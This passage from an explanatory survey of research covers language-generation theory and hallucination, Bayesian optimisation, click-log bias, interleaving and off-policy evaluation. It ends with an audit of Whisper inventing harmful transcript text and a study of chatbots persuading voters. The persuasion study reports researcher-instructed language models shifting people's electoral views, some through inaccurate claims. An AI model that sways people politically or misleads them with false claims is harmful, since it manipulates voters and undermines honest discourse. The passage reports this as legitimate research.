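If the opponent reveals everything and there is no time limit, allowing occasional mistakes can't raise the guarantee above 1/2, because the opponent can still reveal half the strings first. But *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) proves that when the opponent reveals only part of the language, allowing such mistakes gives a guarantee that rises towards full coverage as that part shrinks. If the opponent reveals a steady 1% of the language, an algorithm whose error rate falls to zero can guarantee 99%, while one that must eventually stop making mistakes can guarantee only 0.5%.

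The gain is less impressive than it sounds, because the measure gives full credit for a string however late it appears. An algorithm can achieve the gain by using an ever smaller share of its turns to list every possible string in order, valid or not. It eventually produces every string that the opponent never reveals, and its error rate still falls to zero.

*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by giving each string a deadline based on its place in the order. For some lists, any algorithm that eventually stops making mistakes then has a guaranteed density of zero, however late the deadlines are. The opponent can spend a very long time on strings from a small language that lies inside the true one. An algorithm that avoids mistakes has to stay within the small language, so it misses the deadlines for nearly all other strings.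 Allowing a vanishing rate of mistakes restores the guarantee to 1/2, as long as the deadlines grow faster than linearly with a string's place in the order. This result is the theory's best evidence that some hallucination can make useful breadth possible.

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, studied uncountable collections of languages, which are too large to put in a list. An algorithm can generate from some of these collections only if it is allowed to keep making mistakes, or hallucinations, at a rate that falls to zero. For another collection, an algorithm can stop making mistakes but covers a vanishing share of the language, and no amount of hallucination improves its coverage.

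The original algorithm remembers every example. Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues (2026), in *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory*, showed that an algorithm with no memory can still generate validly, provided it may answer with a set of strings and the opponent does not repeat any string forever. Losing memory reduces breadth much more. With five candidate languages, the best guarantee without memory is that the algorithm's sets will cover a sixth of the language again and again. Remembering the latest thousand examples does not improve this, because the opponent can make them all uninformative. If the algorithm can choose which examples to keep, keeping one raises the guarantee to a third, and keeping three is enough for full coverage.

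High average coverage can also hide gaps, such as a topic or style that a generator almost never produces. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) measure coverage within every large region of the language. They arrange strings in several dimensions, much as language models represent text as lists of numbers. In two or more dimensions, there may be no single best generator. The one that covers one candidate language best may have to do worse on another, so the designer has to decide which candidates matter more.

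### What "in the limit" leaves out

All these guarantees take effect after some finite but unknown number of examples, and real training data is limited. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a fixed number of examples is always enough for a finite family of languages. *Language Generation* (2025) shows that for regular languages, a simple class that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, this number can grow double-exponentially with the size of the family. The quantity $2^{2^n}$, for example, passes four billion when $n$ is 5. For context-free languages, which allow nested structures such as matching brackets, the number has no computable limit. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) describes the algorithmic results as mainly qualitative, and studies a version of the problem with realistic limits on data and computing time.

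Kleinberg and Mullainathan claim that language generation is possible in principle even without the statistical regularities found in real text. They accept that developers should use those regularities, and they did not offer their algorithm as a way to build language models. In their 2026 paper, Kleinberg and Wei add that the theoretical model isolates the limits that come from incomplete information, so its impossibility results hold for any architecture.

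That is a fair defence of the theory, but it limits how far the theory applies to today's systems. The impossibility results assume an opponent who chooses the examples to cause trouble, which ordinary training text doesn't have. The huge data requirements are worst cases too. The game also assumes that every example is valid, but models learn from text with plenty of false statements. The proofs show precisely why avoiding errors can reduce variety, but they can't predict how often a particular chatbot will hallucinate.

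### Choosing the next costly experiment

Peter Frazier at ORIE works on algorithms that choose which experiments to run when experiments are costly. An engineer looking for the best setting for a process can use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far, predicts the result of each untried setting with a measure of uncertainty, and uses these predictions to pick the next test.

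A common rule is to pick the setting with the highest expected improvement. If $f^*$ is the best result so far and $Y$ is the unknown result of a new test, this is

$$\mathrm{EI} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(Y - f^*,\, 0)\bigr].$$

Suppose the best result so far is 10. A setting that is certain to give 10 has an expected improvement of 0. A setting with an even chance of 13 or 5 has an expected improvement of 1.5, half of the possible gain of 3. Its average result is only 9, but a bad result wastes only the test, because the engineer can still use the setting that gave 10.

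The rule therefore depends on good estimates of uncertainty. An overconfident model might also give an average of 9 but predict a result of either 9.5 or 8.5. The expected improvement is then 0, so the engineer skips the test and never gets the result that would have shown the model was wrong. If the model instead overstates its uncertainty, the engineer wastes money testing settings with little chance of success.

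The model is usually a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty is small near settings already tested and grows further away. Geoff Pleiss and Kilian Weinberger, who co-wrote the 2017 calibration study, also helped write GPyTorch, a software package that fits Gaussian processes on GPUs.

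## Studies of systems in use and of the people who use them

Frazier's methods help someone choose the next experiment, while Thorsten Joachims works mostly with existing logs of what search engines, shops and news sites showed people and what those people clicked. Such logs are plentiful and easy to collect, but people tend to click whatever comes first, so a click reflects both a result's quality and its position on the page. A system trained on raw clicks therefore partly learns to repeat its own earlier choices.

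### What a click reveals

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues separated the two influences by tracking searchers' eyes. They asked Cornell undergraduates to use Google to answer ten questions, such as where New York's tallest mountain is, and got usable eye-tracking data from 29 of 34 students. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more.

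Google might have put the better result first. To test this, the researchers ran a second round, with usable eye-tracking data from 16 of 22 students. A program between the students and Google secretly changed the results for some of them, swapping the top two for one group and reversing the order of the whole page for another. None of the students suspected anything. Judges who had not taken part then assessed which results looked more promising.

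On the unaltered pages, students who clicked only one of the top two results chose the first 19 times out of 20 when the judges preferred it, and 5 times out of 7 when the judges preferred the second. Seven cases are very few, but the swapped group also tended to choose the first result when the judges preferred the second, doing so in 10 of 17 cases. Joachims and colleagues call this tendency trust bias. The study had few students, all using one search engine, so it is better evidence that the bias exists than of how large it is.

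Students noticed the quality of the results. On the reversed pages they clicked less often and further down, at an average rank of 4.03 instead of 2.66. But the results they chose near the top were worse than the ones other students chose there, so a click also depends on the other results shown.

The researchers addressed this by treating clicks as comparisons between results. If someone skips the second result and clicks the third, the third probably looked better. Preferences inferred this way agreed with the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time in the first round. Guessing would have agreed 50% of the time, and two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. Accuracy did not change significantly when the researchers swapped or reversed the results.

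Another rule assumed that people prefer a result they click to the one just below it. It scored 84.1% in the first round, but much of that came from agreeing with Google's order. Someone who always clicked the first result would have given the rule a score of 62.4%. On the reversed pages, the rule's score fell to 70%.

### Comparing two rankings on one page

Comparisons were also the better way to test a whole search engine. In 2008 Filip Radlinski, Madhu Kurup and Joachims experimented on the live search engine of arXiv, an online archive of research papers. They deliberately made its ranking worse in several steps, so they knew which version should do better in each comparison.

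The researchers first showed the versions of the ranking separately and compared eight measures of user behaviour, including the number of clicks, how often people rephrased a query and how often they gave up on a page of results. None of the measures reliably showed which ranking was better with the traffic available.

They then tried interleaving, which merges two rankings into one page and counts which ranking's results attract more clicks. In one version, a coin toss decides which ranking goes first in each round, and each ranking adds its highest result that isn't yet on the page. Both this method and a second way of merging the lists identified the better ranking accurately and consistently. Interleaving has an advantage because the same person, with the same query, chooses between the two rankings, and neither is at the top of the page more often.

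The technique spread beyond Cornell. *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics* found that, for detecting very small differences in quality, interleaving on 50,000 page views was about as reliable as having people judge the results of 5,000 queries. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* reports ten experiments in which interleaving was 60 times as sensitive as A/B tests, which show each version to a separate group of users.

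Interleaving still measures only what people click, so a ranking full of misleading titles could win. It also requires showing the new ranking's results to real users, which is a drawback if the results might be harmful.

### Testing a policy before release

Off-policy evaluation avoids that exposure by using the old policy's records to estimate how a new one would perform. Suppose a website showed item A on 80% of 1,000 visits and item B on the rest. People clicked A 80 times and B 40 times, so the old policy earned clicks on 12% of visits. Inverse-propensity weighting multiplies each click by the ratio of the new policy's probability of showing that item to the old policy's.

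| Item | Visits | Clicks | Weight for an even split | Weight for B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 80 | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 0 / 0.8 = 0 |
| B | 200 | 40 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 |
| Estimated click rate | | | (50 + 100) / 1,000 = 15% | (0 + 200) / 1,000 = 20% |

In general, for visitor $x_i$, item $a_i$ and reward $r_i$ (here 1 for a click and 0 otherwise), the estimated value of a new policy $\pi$ from $n$ visits under the old policy $\pi_0$ is

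$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}.$$

In the first example, the two click rates alone give the same answers. The weights become necessary when the old policy's chance of showing A or B varied between visitors. Suppose 500 keen visitors click on either option 30% of the time and 500 casual ones click on either 10% of the time, so A and B are equally good. If the old policy showed B to 80% of the keen visitors and 20% of the casual ones, and A to the rest, B's raw click rate would be 26% and A's 14%. Dividing each click by the probability that the visitor would be shown that option, then averaging over all 1,000 visitors, gives 20% for both.

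This correction works only if the log contains the right probabilities. If an editor had manually steered B towards keen visitors but the log recorded only that B appeared half the time, the estimate for B would go back to 26%, and no one could detect the mistake from the data.

The method also can't assess an item that the old policy never showed. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, point out that in such cases even an unlimited log may not lead to the best policy. A policy that always made the same choice for the same kind of visitor leaves especially large gaps. The current system therefore needs some randomness in its choices if its log is to be used to test a future one.

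Estimates for rarely shown items are unstable because they depend on few visitors. If the old policy showed B once in 1,000 visits, the estimated click rate for showing only B would be 100% if that one visitor clicked and 0% if not. Capping the weights, a common fix, makes the estimate steadier but biases it.

### Choosing a policy from the same records

Using the estimates to search for the best policy makes these errors more dangerous. Among thousands of candidates, some will look excellent only because a few rare clicks happened to favour them, and a search for the highest estimate will tend to find those. Counterfactual risk minimisation, which Swaminathan and Joachims introduced, therefore adds a penalty for uncertainty. It picks the policy $h$ that minimises

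$$\hat{R}(h) + \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(h)}{n}},$$

where $\hat{R}(h)$ is the estimated loss with capped weights, $\mathrm{Var}(h)$ is how much the weighted losses vary from visit to visit, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The rule comes from a proof that, with high probability, a policy's true loss is no higher than a bound of this form. Frazier's expected improvement treats uncertainty in the opposite way. It can favour an uncertain option because the engineer can go and test it, whereas someone working from old records cannot.

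Swaminathan and Joachims also found that the way the loss is scaled can make an untested policy look best. If every loss is zero or more, a policy that avoids everything in the log has an estimated loss of zero, the best possible score, even though the log has no data on its choices. They prevent this by shifting all losses to between −1 and 0, so that only choices supported by the log can improve a policy's score. Their method clearly outperformed earlier ones on several classification problems, though these were benchmark tests, not trials on a live service.

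Weighting becomes much harder when a system has millions of items, because the old policy will have shown most of them rarely or never. The main alternative is to train a model to predict the reward of every item, but its errors can lead the policy to choose the wrong items. Saito, Yao and Joachims (2024), in *POTEC*, combine the two. They sort items into clusters, such as film genres, and use weighting to learn which cluster to choose. A prediction model then picks an item within that cluster. If a catalogue has a million films split equally among 100 genres, and the old policy was equally likely to choose any film, the largest possible weight drops from a million to 100.

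The prediction model can also be less accurate, because it only needs to get the differences between items in the same cluster right. If it overrates every comedy by the same amount, it still picks the right comedy, and the weighted clicks correct the comparison between comedies and dramas. This no longer works if the model is wrong about which comedies are better, so the result depends on how well the clusters suit the data.

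Rankings have even more possible choices. There are about 63 billion billion ways to fill ten places from 100 items, but only 970,200 ways to fill the first three. *Efficient Offline Learning of Ranking Policies via Top-k Policy Decomposition* (Kishimoto, Narita and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Haruka Kiyohara of Cornell, applies weighting to the top few places and uses predictions for the rest. Some earlier methods cut the variance by assuming that people work down a list one item at a time. The 2005 eye-tracking data only roughly support this assumption. Before clicking the third result, students had looked at the first in about 74% of cases and the second in about 83%, although the eye tracker missed some glances.

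Aouali and Sakhi (2026), of the advertising company Criteo, argue in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* that this line of research has concentrated on the wrong difficulty. They accept that better estimators are more accurate but say that training often fails to find the policy that maximises them. They prove that training can stall for a number of steps that grows with the number of items, and that the number of false peaks, where no small change improves the policy, can grow exponentially.

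The researchers prefer a simpler objective, which trains the policy to imitate logged choices and gives more weight to those that earned high rewards. For simple linear models, this objective has no local optimum that falls short of the best solution. In tests on catalogues of 60,000 to a million items, a method's ease of training predicted the quality of the resulting policy better than the accuracy of its estimates did.

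Their argument is partly a defence of POTEC, which they treat as an exception because it only has to search over clusters. They think it succeeds by making the search easier, and they regard it as a way of training with an existing estimator rather than a new estimator. They don't propose using their own objective to measure a policy's value. Someone who wants to know whether a new policy is safe to release still needs an estimator, however the policy was trained.

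All these methods treat each visit separately, which fails when one choice uses up what a later visitor needs. *Off-Policy Learning with Limited Supply* (Tanaka, Narita and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three customers and one each of three coupons. Giving each customer the most profitable coupon left earns 420 on average over all orders of arrival. The best allocation earns 540, because it saves the most valuable coupon for the customer with whom it earns the most.

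### Invented text in speech transcripts

In an audit, researchers give a finished system inputs whose correct outputs they already know. They can use this method to look for errors that neither the system nor its users detect, which a log of clicks won't show. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke, Anna Seo Gyeong Choi and colleagues audited Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system. Koenecke and Choi were in Information Science at Cornell. Whisper generates its transcript much as a language model generates text, so it can also hallucinate.

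The researchers used 13,140 short audio segments from AphasiaBank, a research archive of recorded speech. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and others formed a comparison group. The researchers transcribed the recordings twice in the spring of 2023 and checked by hand the places where the two transcripts disagreed. This method catches invented text that changes between runs but can miss invented text that stays the same, so the true rate may be higher than the one they found.

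Roughly 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The researchers classed 38% of these inventions as harmful because they described violence, made up facts about people such as names or health conditions, or falsely implied an authoritative source. Inventions appeared in 1.7% of transcripts for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. They were more common in recordings with longer pauses, which are typical of aphasia. The pauses could plausibly explain the gap, but the team did not vary them experimentally.

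In December 2023, the researchers retested the recordings that had led Whisper to invent text, and most no longer did. This suggests OpenAI had improved the system, but the retest couldn't reveal new failures on other recordings. A hospital also can't tell from the audit how often Whisper would invent text in its own consultations, where the speakers, microphones and pauses are different. To find out, it would have to keep the audio and check a sample of its transcripts against it.

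### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) measured a language model's effect on people in *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, published in *Nature*. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, is a professor of information science at Cornell. The team randomly assigned people to talk with a language model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. The experiments involved 2,306 people before the 2024 US presidential election, 1,530 before Canada's 2025 federal election and 2,118 before Poland's 2025 presidential election.

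In the United States, a model's arguments for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a model's arguments for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, voters who had favoured the other candidate shifted by around 10 points. Even the smaller American effects were larger than those that researchers usually find for political advertisements.

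The models persuaded people mainly by offering facts and evidence, and they became much less persuasive when the researchers told them not to use any. Most of their claims were accurate, but in all three countries the models arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims, for reasons the experiment does not establish. Models on both sides still moved people towards their candidates, so persuasiveness and accuracy need to be tested separately.

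Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the conversations caused the shifts. In an ordinary chatbot log, people who discuss politics with a model may already differ from those who don't. However, the participants had agreed to join a study and were talking to a model with a single aim, whereas in a real campaign many voters would never start such a conversation and some would also hear from the other side. The researchers measured what people said about the candidates and how they intended to vote, not the votes they cast.
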